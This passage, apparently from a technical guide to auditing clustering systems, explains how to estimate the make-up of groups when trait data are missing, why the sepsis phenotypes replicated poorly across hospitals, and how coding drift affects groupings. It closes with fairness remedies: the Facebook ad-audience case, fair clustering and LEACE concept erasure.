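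Those figures came from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which knew students' origins but released only totals. For each combination of education, age and distance, Holstege and colleagues took the share of students with a non-European background, s, and the number of students in the cluster, n. The estimate for the cluster is

estimated share = Σ (n × s) / Σ n

If a cluster has 300 students from a combination with a share of 50% and 700 from one with a share of 20%, the estimate is 29%.

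This estimate is probably quite accurate, because every combination lies entirely within one cluster. The main source of error is that Statistics Netherlands rounded its counts to the nearest ten and withheld very small groups. A hospital that tried the same thing with postcodes would get a less reliable estimate. If 30% of a postcode's residents belong to a minority, the share among its residents in group 2 could still be 60%, because the software also sorts patients by other things, and the estimate would miss that difference.

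An overseer can use the estimates to apply the t-closeness test to the Dutch clusters. The average share across all three is about 19%. Cluster 3's share is 22 percentage points higher, so it fails at t = 0.1, while the other two clusters pass.

Comparing 3% with 50% overstates the gap between students of different backgrounds, because each cluster contained students of both backgrounds. If background made no difference to the ratings within a cluster, about 28% of students with a non-European background would have been rated high risk, compared with 18% of the others. Cluster 2 contained more of the high-risk students than cluster 3 because it was much larger. An auditor who investigated only the worst cluster would have missed more than half of the high-risk students.

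Holstege and colleagues repeated the analysis for 2019. By then the grant was open to new applicants only in vocational education, though some students in higher education who had started earlier still received it. They found two clusters. One contained only students in higher professional education, of whom 17% were rated high risk, and its estimated non-European share was 14%. In the other, 96% of the students were in vocational education, 46% were rated high risk, and the estimated non-European share was 36%.

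Without the national statistics, the auditors would have known only that the rule disadvantaged vocational students who lived near their parents. Someone would still have had to suspect a link to migration background. Clustering can therefore show an auditor where to look when trait data are missing, but it cannot establish which trait is involved or whether the treatment is unlawful. DUO had also investigated only 3,179 of the students, so the audit could not determine whether the high-risk ratings were accurate.

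### Traits inside medical embeddings

Groups in a neural network's embedding can also follow sensitive traits. One way to check is to plot the embeddings on a two-dimensional map and colour each point by the trait, but an even mix of colours is weak evidence that the trait is absent. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) plotted patients this way by sex or race for models that learn from X-rays and text, and the colours looked well mixed. Yet classifiers trained on the same embeddings identified patients' sex and age better than chance for every model.

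Race was harder to identify from the embeddings. A small neural network could do it, but a classifier that looks only at each patient's nearest neighbours did little better than chance for almost all the models. K-means clustering also depends on distance, so if a patient's neighbours are no more likely than other patients to share the patient's race, clusters of the same embeddings probably won't follow race very closely. A program trained on those embeddings could still learn to use race.

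A study from November 2026, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026), measured how well simple classifiers could read three traits from chest X-ray embeddings. The scores are AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| Model | Age | Race | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| DINOv2 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| RAD-DINO | 0.90 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

The study also found that, within each model, patients whose traits were easier to read were not more vulnerable to leaks of private information. In this collection of X-rays, the correlations never exceeded 0.035 in size. The model that encoded the traits most strongly also leaked the most, but with only three models this could easily be a coincidence. As with the probes discussed earlier, a readable trait is mainly a reason to look further, here by clustering the embeddings and computing each group's make-up.

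Auditors may need to search more broadly in language models. *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) found that the open model OLMo-7B-Instruct stored a patient's gender in a very specific part of its activity, while race was more spread out. An auditor who looked for a single "race" feature in such a model might find nothing and wrongly conclude that the model does not use race.

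### When another trait explains the difference

A group that is skewed on a sensitive trait may be tracking something else. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 X-ray models and found that false-alarm rates differed significantly by type of insurance in 116 of them, even within the same hospital. But the insurance groups also differed in age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the X-rays of people on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for older people, compared with 32% for private insurance. Among patients in the same age band, the difference remained significant in only 18 models.

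Part of that drop comes from having fewer patients in each comparison. The median difference fell only from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. Age therefore seems to explain some of the gap, but the remaining data are too sparse to rule out a separate effect of insurance.

An overseer can make a similar allowance for age in a t-closeness test. Suppose Medicare covers 90% of a hospital's patients over 60 and 5% of the younger ones. If 40% of all patients are over 60, Medicare covers 39% of patients overall. If 80% of group 2 are over 60, the group's expected share is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5%, or 73%. An actual share of 74% fails the simple test because it is far above the overall 39%, but age accounts for nearly all of the excess.

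This adjustment works only if the variable is well chosen. In the earlier example, missed appointments were one of the clues that made a group two thirds minority. Comparing only patients who had missed the same number of appointments would remove part of that skew from the results without changing who was in the group.

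## Checking whether a category holds in other hospitals and later years

The four sepsis phenotypes come from SENECA (Sepsis Endotyping in Emergency Care), a US project that looked for types of sepsis that doctors could recognize soon after a patient arrives. Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, used 20,189 cases from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals between 2010 and 2012. They chose 29 routine variables, such as age, blood pressure and lab results, and took the most abnormal value from the first six hours. They filled gaps with estimates and ran consensus clustering with k-means, which pointed to four groups:

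| Phenotype | Share of cases | Typical patients | Died in hospital | Died within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | 33% | Fewest abnormal results | 2% | 5% |
| β | 27% | Older, more chronic illness, kidney problems | 5% | 13% |
| γ | 27% | More inflammation, higher temperature, low albumin | 15% | 24% |
| δ | 13% | Low blood pressure, high lactate, liver damage | 32% | 40% |

The effect of treatment seemed to depend on patients' phenotypes. Seymour and colleagues ran simulations that resampled patients from a trial of early goal-directed therapy, a protocol for stabilizing patients in septic shock. With the trial's actual mix of phenotypes, none of the simulations showed a benefit and 15% showed harm. When most patients had the α phenotype, 35% showed a benefit. When half had the δ phenotype, over 60% showed harm.

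Other researchers soon planned to use the groups. The trial protocol *Assessment of implementation methods in sepsis* calls them "previously validated" and proposes to test whether a one-hour bundle of treatments helps γ and δ patients most.

### Two tests that both go by the name "validation"

A frozen-centroid test keeps the old centroids and assigns each new patient to the nearest one. A re-clustering test runs the whole method again on the new patients and compares the new groups with the old.

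The frozen-centroid test is hard to fail. Every patient is nearest to some centroid, and patients assigned to a centroid with high creatinine will tend to have high creatinine. As with the evenly spread scores, new patients can fall into clusters with the same averages as the original clusters even if there are no real groups.

Seymour and colleagues ran this test on 583 patients with pneumonia and 4,737 patients from three sepsis trials, and found all four phenotypes with similar profiles. Demerle, Kennedy and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective validation of clinical sepsis phenotypes*, assigned 549 patients from 2018 and 2019 to the phenotypes in the same way.

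Seymour and colleagues also re-clustered 43,086 cases from 2013 and 2014 and again found four groups, with similar sizes and average profiles. This is better evidence, but the cases came from the same 12 hospitals, which probably kept many of the same practices and record systems.

The death rates also give reason to doubt that the new groups match the old ones. In the new groups, 28-day mortality was 9%, 11%, 9% and 29%, compared with 5%, 13%, 24% and 40% before. Mortality across all patients had fallen from about 17% to 12%, yet it nearly doubled in α, while γ went from the second-highest mortality to a tie with α for the lowest. The new α and γ probably contained somewhat different patients from the old ones, which can happen even when average profiles look alike. To check, an overseer has to assign the same patients using both sets of centroids and count how often the assignments agree.

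### Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo

Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, made this comparison on 48,246 cases from three European cities. In each city they:

1. clustered the local patients from scratch, again with k set to 4
2. numbered the new clusters 1 to 4 so that they matched α to δ as closely as possible
3. assigned the same patients to the nearest SENECA centroid
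4. measured how well the two assignments agreed.

One of their measures was Cohen's kappa. If p_o is the share of patients who get matching labels and p_e is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Step 2 is necessary because kappa, unlike the adjusted Rand index (ARI), depends on the labels.

| City | Cases | Kappa | ARI |
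|---|---|---|---|
| Stockholm | 30,865 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| Oxford | 15,575 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Oslo | 1,806 | 0.37 | 0.27 |

If the four groups were equally large, chance agreement would be 25%, and these kappas would mean that only 49% to 55% of patients got the same phenotype from the American centroids as from the hospital's own.

The profiles show what went wrong:

| Group | SENECA | Stockholm and Oxford | Oslo |
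|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (α) | Fewest abnormal results | Fewer chronic illnesses, little else unusual | Older, nothing stands out |
| 2 (β) | Older, chronic illness, kidney problems | Older, chronic illness, kidney problems, inflammation | Older, kidney problems, inflammation |
| 3 (γ) | Inflammation, higher temperature, low albumin | Younger, low blood counts | Younger, liver problems |
| 4 (δ) | Low blood pressure, high lactate, liver damage | Liver problems, high lactate | Younger, reduced consciousness |

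The kidney group reappeared everywhere, but group 3 described one kind of patient in Pennsylvania, another in Stockholm and Oxford, and a third in Oslo. A treatment rule for "group 3" would therefore apply to different kinds of patients depending on the location.

The European groups did have some similarities. Yoon and colleagues assigned the Stockholm patients to clusters using each set of centroids in turn. The assignments from Oxford's centroids had an ARI of 0.57 with Stockholm's own clusters, compared with 0.32 for Oslo's and 0.30 for SENECA's. All four sets of centroids gave the same assignment for 41% of the patients.

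### Why different death rates do not validate a grouping

Yoon and colleagues also reported deaths in hospital within 28 days for the SENECA groups in each city. The table sets them beside the original in-hospital figures:

| Where | α | β | γ | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 2% | 5% | 15% | 32% |
| Stockholm | 5% | 13% | 19% | 33% |
| Oxford | 7% | 14% | 12% | 21% |
| Oslo | 10% | 19% | 18% | 44% |

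Stockholm had the lowest kappa of the three cities, although its row looks like a successful replication because it has the same order and nearly the same δ.

Yoon and colleagues note that almost any such division of patients will produce groups with different death rates. Suppose that patients have no distinct types, that their severity is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that their risk of death rises steadily with severity from 0% to 40%. Cutting them into four equal groups by severity still gives death rates of 5%, 15%, 25% and 35%, which is close to the 28-day figures for the four phenotypes.

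Seymour and colleagues had considered this objection. They found that dividing trial patients into quarters by APACHE, a standard severity score, gave a similar range of death rates. They argued that the phenotypes still captured more than severity, because the quarters had different patterns of blood markers from the phenotypes, and because changing the mix of quarters in the simulated trial altered its conclusions less than changing the mix of phenotypes did. This is a reasonable argument that the phenotypes carry extra information, but it doesn't show that another hospital's patients would form the same groups.

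Death rates can still be evidence against a grouping. When *Treatment effect of intravenous high-dose selenium in sepsis phenotypes* applied the four phenotypes to a selenium trial, early mortality in the α group was 20.8%, compared with 5% to 16% in the original cohorts. Long-term mortality did not differ between the groups. A hospital that assumed α patients were at low risk would have been wrong about the patients in this trial.

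### What may explain the poor agreement

Yoon and colleagues offer several explanations:

- **Instability.** The clusters may be unstable despite the consensus method, or four may be the wrong number.
- **Timing.** Patients may reach hospital at different stages of the illness. In *Representation Learning and Spectral Clustering for the Development and External Validation*, which derived its own four sepsis groups, 48% of patients changed group within six hours of arrival.
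- **Missing results.** In the SENECA data, 21 of the 29 variables were missing for more than 20% of patients, and 12 of these were missing for more than half. The original groups therefore rest partly on estimated values.
- **The measurements.** Routine tests may not separate the underlying types, if there are any.

Clustering two random halves of Stockholm's patients separately would test the first explanation. If the clusters from the two halves agreed no better than those from the two cities, instability alone could account for the poor agreement between the cities.

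The replication was not exact either. SENECA used the percentage of bands, which are immature white cells, with a median of 7%. The European hospitals instead used the percentage of all neutrophils, with medians of 81% to 86%. Oslo lacked three variables and included only patients seen by an emergency response team. Each city also scaled its own data, so a patient with average creatinine for Oslo got the same scaled value as one with average creatinine for Stockholm, even if their measured levels differed.

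These differences probably lowered the agreement. But any hospital that adopted the phenotypes would have its own missing data, substitute variables and patients, so it might see low agreement too. Yoon and colleagues conclude that the phenotypes may not suit universal clinical use in their current form. Researchers are still proposing new ones. For example, Zha, Cui and colleagues (2026) used k-means to derive phenotypes from 25 variables in *Derivation of a novel clinical phenotype of sepsis in critically ill patients*.

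### Lung-failure groups that replicated better

In acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), inflamed lungs cannot supply enough oxygen. According to *Clinical Phenotyping in Acute Respiratory Distress Syndrome*, in 2014 Calfee and colleagues found two groups of ARDS patients. They used latent class analysis, a relative of clustering that estimates each patient's probability of belonging to each hidden class. The "hyperinflammatory" group had much higher levels of inflammatory markers in the blood and more severe organ failure. Its 90-day mortality was 44% in one trial and 51% in another, compared with 23% and 19% for the "hypoinflammatory" group.

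Later ARDS studies kept finding the same two profiles. The hyperinflammatory group made up about 30% to 40% of patients across several large trials, according to *Advances in acute respiratory distress syndrome*. A 2026 review, *Acute respiratory distress syndrome subphenotypes*, calls the two groups the most reproducible biological framework for ARDS. Finding the same profiles again is a looser standard than the patient-by-patient agreement that Yoon and colleagues measured, so the two cases are not strictly comparable.

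The ARDS groups may be easier to reproduce because there are only two, separated by a single boundary. Their main variables are also direct measurements of inflammation, which a trial can take from every patient instead of relying on the tests doctors ordered. The most severe sepsis group, δ, may be similarly reproducible. *Identification of a hyperinflammatory sepsis phenotype using protein biomarker and clinical data* found a small, very ill group in a sepsis trial that resembled δ, although the study used different variables.

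When researchers grouped ARDS patients by markers from the lungs instead of the blood, the groups did not match the original blood-based ones. The original two groups also appear in ventilated patients without ARDS, so they may describe critical illness in general. The groups seemed to respond differently to treatment in earlier trials, but *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* notes that this still needs confirmation in new trials.

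A frozen classifier can also perform poorly in a new population. *Biological subphenotypes in patients hospitalized with suspected infection in Thailand* applied the North American ARDS classification to 585 patients. The classifier labelled 61% of all patients and 78% of those with organ failure as hyperinflammatory, which did not fit earlier reports. Mortality was far higher in the hyperinflammatory group (22% against 4%), so an overseer who checked only deaths would have missed the problem.

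### How a name comes to mean something else

A group can also stop fitting the hospital whose data produced it. One possible cause is ontology drift, a change over time in what codes, definitions or categories refer to, even where their names stay the same. This can be hard to distinguish from a change in the patients using the data alone. An overseer needs to separate three causes, because each calls for a different response.

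**The disease or its care changes.** COVID-19 vaccination at first lowered the average age of patients at risk, and HIV infection went from a strong predictor of early death to a chronic condition (Paiva, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2024, *A New Natural Language Processing–Inspired Methodology*). A change in medical practice can also change how a definition applies. Researchers commonly date the onset of sepsis partly by when doctors order antibiotics and take samples to test for infection. At a Boston hospital, staff began to take fewer samples in the first ten hours of intensive care, and the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. *AI Gone Astray* (Yang, Karstens and colleagues, 2022) links the later recorded onset to the reduced sampling, so the patients may not have fallen ill any later.

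The same habit could affect the phenotypes, because SENECA included only patients who had such a sample taken, received antibiotics and showed signs of organ failure soon after arrival. If doctors took samples later, some patients would be excluded before clustering.

**Recording or billing changes.** The Boston hospital that supplies MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care records, replaced its record system in 2008, and heart rate moved from item 211 to item 220045. *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (Nestor, McDermott and colleagues, 2019) measured how much this hurt models that predict death. One model's AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell by as much as 0.29. When experts grouped the 181 raw items into 68 clinical concepts, so that both items counted as heart rate, the drop was only 0.06. When models were retrained every year on all earlier data, only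 one type began to recover, and that took about two years.

Clusters would be just as vulnerable. After the switch, item 211 would be empty for every new patient. Software that records missing values might put all of these patients in a new group, while software that fills gaps with the average would give them all an ordinary heart rate.

Billing rules can affect diagnosis codes more subtly. Stummer (2026) explains in *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* that a German doctor may record borderline high blood pressure under the code for ordinary hypertension because that code justifies the visit. In Spain, a new death certificate abruptly changed the recorded causes of death in 2009, according to Sáez, Gutiérrez-Sacristán and colleagues (2020) in *EHRtemporalVariability*.

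Old records can change. Lee, Kumagai and colleagues (2026) extracted the 2022 diagnoses from five Japanese hospitals in 2023, 2024 and 2025 (*Temporal Variability in Diagnosis Code Distributions Across Extraction Time Points*). The total number of diagnoses barely changed, but one code for ear disorders lost 20% of its records between the first extraction and the last, possibly because doctors enter provisional diagnoses to justify tests and remove them later.

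**The terminology changes.** In October 2015, US hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth version of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the standard list of diagnosis codes, and the number of codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* (Lee, Yin and Zhang, 2023) reports that 27% of the old codes had convoluted translations and 3% had none. Even after the researchers translated the codes in US insurance claims using official tables, the recorded frequency of some diagnoses, including chronic heart disease, roughly doubled. A model trained on data up to 2013 lost accuracy gradually at first, then sharply between October and December 2015.

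Yang and colleagues found a similar effect in a sepsis predictor that they built from the published inputs of a commercial tool. Its AUC fell from 0.729 in 2008–2010 to 0.525 in 2017–2019, which is close to guessing. Without the ICD codes, it fell only from 0.716 to 0.671. Including the codes therefore created a large risk, even though they added almost nothing to accuracy when the researchers mixed all years together.

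*Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) clustered years instead of patients. It translated the codes of 239,246 MIMIC admissions from 2008 to 2019 into broad chapters and measured how much the data differed between each pair of years. The years fell into two periods, roughly before and after the 2015 switch to new codes. Models that predict death did best when their training and test years came from the same period. The break appeared in 2014 because MIMIC hides exact dates and the estimated years can be off by one.

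Fernández-Narro and colleagues report a significant association between the periods in the data and the periods in model performance (p-values mostly of 0.02 or 0.03). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because any two quantities that drift steadily over 12 years will both split into early and late years and pass the same test, even if they are unrelated. Better evidence that the codes were the cause is that the largest changes were in the chapters that the new version reorganized, while the share of patients who died stayed stable.

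This kind of change could partly affect the sepsis phenotypes, because one of the 29 variables, a count of chronic illnesses, comes from ICD codes. Chronic illness is a main feature of the β phenotype.

### Frozen or refitted clusters

A hospital that keeps using a grouping must either freeze the centroids or refit them as data arrive. Suppose six patients have severity scores of 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7. K-means with two groups gives centroids of 2 and 6, so the boundary is at 4. A year later, six new patients have scores 1.5 higher: 2.5, 3.5, 4.5, 6.5, 7.5 and 8.5.

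With frozen centroids, the patient at 4.5 joins the high group, which now has four members. If the software refits them, they move to 3.5 and 7.5 and the boundary moves to 5.5, so each group has three members again.

The overseer needs to know why the scores rose before choosing between refitting the clusters and keeping the centroids frozen. If a new laboratory machine reads 1.5 too high, refitting corrects the error, while frozen centroids put some patients in the wrong group. If the patients really are sicker, frozen centroids show this, but refitting hides it because the high group stays the same size and a patient who would have qualified for it last year no longer does.

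Scaling can cause an accidental refit. If the software rescales each year's data to have an average of 0, it removes the 1.5-point rise before assigning anyone to a group, even though the centroids haven't changed. A hospital that wants frozen groups should also keep the original scaling.

A sensible approach is to use the frozen version for assignments while a refitted version runs in the background without affecting anyone. When their assignments begin to differ, staff investigate. If they adopt the refitted version, they should give it a new version number and keep the name "group 3" only if that group still contains mostly the same patients.

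### Matching old groups to new ones

To check this, the overseer assigns one set of patients by both versions and counts the overlaps. Here is an invented example with 1,000 patients:

| | New A | New B | New C | New D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 300 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 330 |
| Old 2 | 20 | 220 | 20 | 10 | 270 |
| Old 3 | 40 | 30 | 110 | 90 | 270 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 10 | 100 | 20 | 130 |
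| Total | 360 | 280 | 240 | 120 | 1,000 |

The aim is to pair each old group with a different new one so that as many patients as possible stay in matching groups. Picking the largest overlaps in turn can miss the best arrangement. Here it pairs 1 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C, which leaves 4 with D and a total of 650 matching patients. Keeping the first two pairs but matching 3 with D and 4 with C gives 710. Four groups can be paired in only 24 ways, so software can try them all. For larger numbers of groups, the standard Hungarian algorithm finds the best arrangement.

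The best pairing always gives every group a partner, however poor. The overseer should therefore measure each pair separately:

overlap = patients in both groups / patients in at least one of them

The overlap is 0.77 for groups 1 and A, 0.67 for 2 and B, 0.30 for 3 and D, and 0.37 for 4 and C. If the hospital requires an overlap of at least 0.5, it keeps the names of groups 1 and 2 and retires "group 3" and "group 4". Two thirds of old group 3 falls outside its successor, D, even though kappa for the whole table is 0.61, which might look acceptable.

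Yoon and colleagues matched centroids by distance, which works without a shared set of patients. But this method requires the same variables and scaling in both versions, and two centroids can be close even if the boundaries around them differ.

### What to log and which signals to watch

Along with the centroids and settings in the inventory, the hospital should store with each assignment:

- the version of the clusters, so that "version 2, group 3" cannot be confused with "version 1, group 3"
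- the distances to the nearest and second-nearest centroids
- the version of every coding system behind the variables
- the date on which someone extracted the data, and the version of the dataset
- the record system and item numbers that supplied each measurement.

It should also keep a dated list of changes in laboratory machines, forms, billing rules and treatment guidelines. For the codes, Stummer proposes a "Terminology Version Gate" that labels each record with its coding version, flags any analysis that mixes versions, and sets aside codes with no translation instead of forcing them into the nearest match.

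With these records, the overseer can compare four signals from month to month:

| Likely cause | Group sizes | Distance to nearest centroid | Feature profile | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More patients of a known type | That group grows | Steady | Steady within groups | Changes overall, steady within groups |
| A new form of disease | May change | Rises for some patients | Medically related measurements change together | May change for those patients |
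| Better treatment | Steady | Steady | Steady | Falls |
| New recording or billing rules | Jump, often at one hospital | Often rises | Items from one form, machine or billing category change | Steady overall, may change within groups |
| Revised terminology | Jump on a release date | Rises if codes are among the variables | Coded diagnoses change, lab results do not | Steady overall, may change within groups |

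These are only clues, since two causes can coincide. Death rates within groups are especially easy to misread. If a faulty machine puts mildly ill patients in the severe group, that group's death rate falls even though nobody's treatment has improved.

The Jensen–Shannon distance can summarize a change in group sizes. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with nothing in common. If p_i is a group's old share, q_i is its new share and m_i is the average of the two, then

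distance = √[½ Σ p_i log₂(p_i / m_i) + ½ Σ q_i log₂(q_i / m_i)]

If four groups go from 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of patients to 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%, the distance between the two distributions is about 0.13. Lee, Kumagai and colleagues used the same measure for diagnosis codes. The distance between extractions stayed below 0.008 at four hospitals but reached 0.03 at the fifth, which flagged that hospital for a closer look. An overseer should base the alarm level on the hospital's own history, because small groups vary by chance and some illnesses, such as flu, return every year.

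### The Drift Sentinel proposal

Stummer's "Drift Sentinel" would automate part of this diagnosis for medical codes. It stores a "semantic fingerprint" of each code, which records the other codes that appear with it, the patients who receive it, its pattern over time and how its use varies between institutions. At set intervals it compares the current fingerprint with the original. If they differ by more than a threshold, it raises an alert and suggests a cause:

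- **Epidemiological:** medically related codes change together.
- **Administrative:** codes in the same billing category change together.
- **Terminological:** the change coincides with a new release of the terminology.

Nobody has yet shown that the design works on real hospital data. Stummer supplies about 250 lines of example code that runs on invented records, and states that the design has not been empirically validated.

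The rules could well misidentify the cause of a change. Medically related codes often share a billing category, so an epidemic and a new payment rule may look alike. Release dates can mislead too. Sáez and colleagues found an abrupt change in the diagnosis codes of a Boston children's hospital in October 1998. Because it coincided with the yearly ICD update, the Drift Sentinel's rule would have attributed it to the terminology, but the documented revisions did not seem to explain it, and the researchers never found the cause.

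Past events with known causes would make a good first test. Researchers could run the AI system on records from when the record system changed in 2008, when the codes changed in 2015 and when COVID-19 vaccination began, and count how often it identifies the right cause.

A hospital that expects a change can also measure its effect directly. Before switching to a new coding system, staff could code the same 500 patients under both systems and assign each patient to a group once with each set of codes. The patients and their treatment are identical, so if 60 patients change group, the new codes caused the change.

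## Removing or constraining an unwanted category

Suppose the checks show that group 2 follows a scanner, or that it consists mainly of patients from one ethnic minority. The hospital can intervene at four places:

| Place | What changes | Main cost | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | The software still forms the group, but nobody receives its number | Members lose any benefit the group brought | Members are still treated the same way, or the missing number gives them away |
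| Inputs | Analysts delete or correct variables | Useful information goes too | Other variables rebuild much the same group |
| Embedding | A formula or further training removes traces of the trait | Medical information linked to the trait may go too | A stronger classifier still finds the trait |
| Clustering rule | The algorithm may return only groups with an acceptable make-up | Members of a group have less in common | The groups meet the limit but make no medical sense |

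Hiding the output is the quickest option, and Google chose it when it blocked FLoC cohorts that visited sensitive sites too often. It suits a hospital that needs to stop using a group while it investigates. But if only the patients in group 2 have a blank where the number should be, the blank shows who is in group 2. Hiding every group's number avoids this, but then the hospital can't use the groups that had no problems either.

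### Deleting inputs: Facebook's Special Ad Audiences

Advertisers on Facebook could upload a list of people, such as their customers, and the software would find other users who shared "common qualities" with them. Nobody defined those qualities, so the "Lookalike" audience was a self-generated category. Facebook settled a lawsuit by the National Fair Housing Alliance and others in March 2019 by agreeing to change the tool for housing, job and credit ads. The new version, Special Ad Audiences, ignored age, gender, zip code, religious views and several other profile fields, but still used people's online behaviour.

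Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether the new tool's audiences were less skewed than the old tool's. They took lists of 10,000 people from public voter records, which give each voter's age and gender, and used both tools to build an audience from each list. Then they showed both audiences the same ad. When the list contained only women, 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool were women, compared with 91.2% through the new one. When it contained only men, over 99% of the people who saw the ad through the old tool were men, compared with over 95% through the new one.

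Facebook does not report the race of an ad's viewers, so the researchers used its estimates of how many people an ad could reach. If excluding a long list of white voters cuts an audience from 397,000 people to 360,000, about 37,000 people were in both. The researchers repeated this with lists of 900,000 Black and 900,000 white voters from North Carolina and calculated what share of each list's reachable members was in each audience:

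| Voters used to build the audience | Tool | Share of the Black list included | Share of the white list included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The new tool was more skewed than the old one here, measured by ratio. Its audience built from Black voters included people on the Black list at five times the rate of people on the white list, compared with just under four times for the old tool. Over 20 repetitions with other samples, the new tool's skew was slightly smaller. Most members of these audiences were on neither list, so their race is unknown, and the researchers call the result suggestive.

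In another test, Sapiezynski and colleagues acted as an employer looking for people similar to its current staff. They built one Special Ad audience from Facebook employees and another from random phone numbers, and ran the same job ad to both. Men made up 88% of the viewers in the employee-based audience and 54% in the other. The researchers think the skew follows naturally from removing a trait from the inputs while leaving in everything that correlates with it, and they do not accuse Facebook of building the tool incorrectly.

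In the earlier example of three yes-or-no facts, the patients for whom all three were true were 67% minority, in a population that was 20% minority. If the hospital deletes the fact about the eastern districts, the patients for whom both remaining facts are true are still 50% minority. If it deletes a second fact, the figure is 33%. The skew disappears only if the hospital deletes all three facts, which leaves nothing to cluster.

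In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, alleging that its Special Ad Audiences tool discriminated by race and sex, and the two sides settled the same month. Meta had to stop using the tool for housing ads by the end of that year. It also paid $115,054, which the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* case page describes as the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act at the time.

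Meta built a replacement called the Variance Reduction System. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023), the system is meant to make the audience that sees a housing ad resemble the eligible audience in sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Meta and the Justice Department agreed on numerical targets in January 2023, and the department announced court oversight until June 27, 2026. Because the new system measures who sees an ad instead of restricting the inputs, it has to estimate the traits that the old tool was supposed to ignore.

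### Fair clustering and its price

Another approach leaves the data alone and restricts which groupings the algorithm may return. Chierichetti and colleagues introduced it in 2017 under the name fair clustering. Their paper, *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets*, starts from a measure called balance. For a group with a members of one kind and b of another,

balance = min(a/b, b/a)

A group's balance is 1 when it has equal numbers of each kind and 0 when one kind is missing. The balance of a grouping is the balance of its least balanced group. The task is to find the best k groups, by the usual measure of closeness, among all groupings whose balance is at least t.

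Suppose three female patients have severity scores of 1, 2 and 7, and three male patients have scores of 3, 8 and 9. K-means returns {1,2,3} and {7,8,9}, with an inertia of 4. Each group has two patients of one sex and one of the other, so the balance is 0.5. If t is 0.5, this grouping meets the fairness constraint, so imposing the constraint doesn't increase the inertia.

If t is 1, every group needs as many women as men. Two groupings tie for the lowest inertia under this limit, at 31, which is nearly eight times the inertia without the limit. The first, {1,2,3,8} and {7,9}, puts the man with a score of 8 in a group with three mild cases. The second, {1,3} and {2,7,8,9}, instead puts the woman with a score of 2 in a group with the three highest scores. Which patient ends up in the wrong group is therefore arbitrary.

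With thousands of patients, software cannot try every grouping. Chierichetti and colleagues therefore first divide the patients into fairlets, which are tiny sets that each meet the required balance. An ordinary clustering method then combines the fairlets into larger groups, which also meet the required balance. In the example, the fairlets {1,3}, {2,8} and {7,9} lead to the first of the two groupings.

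Most later methods build the constraint into the clustering algorithm, while others change the data beforehand or adjust the finished groups, according to *Fair Clustering with Clusterlets* (2025). Much recent work, such as *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026), deals with large datasets. *Attraction-Repulsion clustering with applications to fairness* (2019) offers a softer method that gets close to full balance but doesn't guarantee it. The paper reports balance, silhouette and clustering cost together, and an overseer should ask for all three.

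A hospital that assigns new patients to the group with the nearest centroid loses the balance. The centroids of the balanced groups are 3.5 and 8, so this rule would put the man with a score of 8 back among the severe cases.

The strongest objection to requiring balance is that a balanced group may not be medically useful when the trait being balanced is medically relevant. Suppose a hospital has equal numbers of men and women and requires a balance of 1 by sex. A group containing 40 women with pre-eclampsia, a complication of pregnancy, must then also contain 40 men. Balancing the sepsis phenotypes by age would similarly break up β, whose members are typically older. Balance makes much more sense for housing ads, because race and sex don't affect whether someone needs a home. For patients, it would be better to require balance only among people with the same medical need, though someone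 would have to define that need.

### Erasing a trait from the embedding

When software clusters embeddings, there may be no column to delete. Concept erasure instead changes the embeddings so that they no longer reveal a chosen trait. The best-known method comes from *LEACE* (2023). It gives the cases with the trait and the cases without it the same average embedding, and otherwise changes the embeddings as little as possible. For a yes-or-no trait, the new embedding is

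r(x) = x − δ × [δ · Σ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δ · Σ⁻¹δ]

Here x is the original embedding, μ is the average over all cases and δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the numbers in the embedding vary together.

Suppose images from scanner A have an average embedding of (4, 3) and equally many images from scanner B have an average of (0, 0). If each scanner's images vary equally in all directions, the formula just removes the differences between images along the line through the two averages. An image at (5, 5) moves to (1.4, 2.3), and both averages move to (2, 1.5). Analysts need scanner labels to work out the formula, but they can then apply it to images without labels.

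Once the averages match, a linear classifier, which scores each case by a weighted sum of its numbers, can do no better than a constant guess. This is guaranteed only for linear classifiers and only on the data used to fit the formula.

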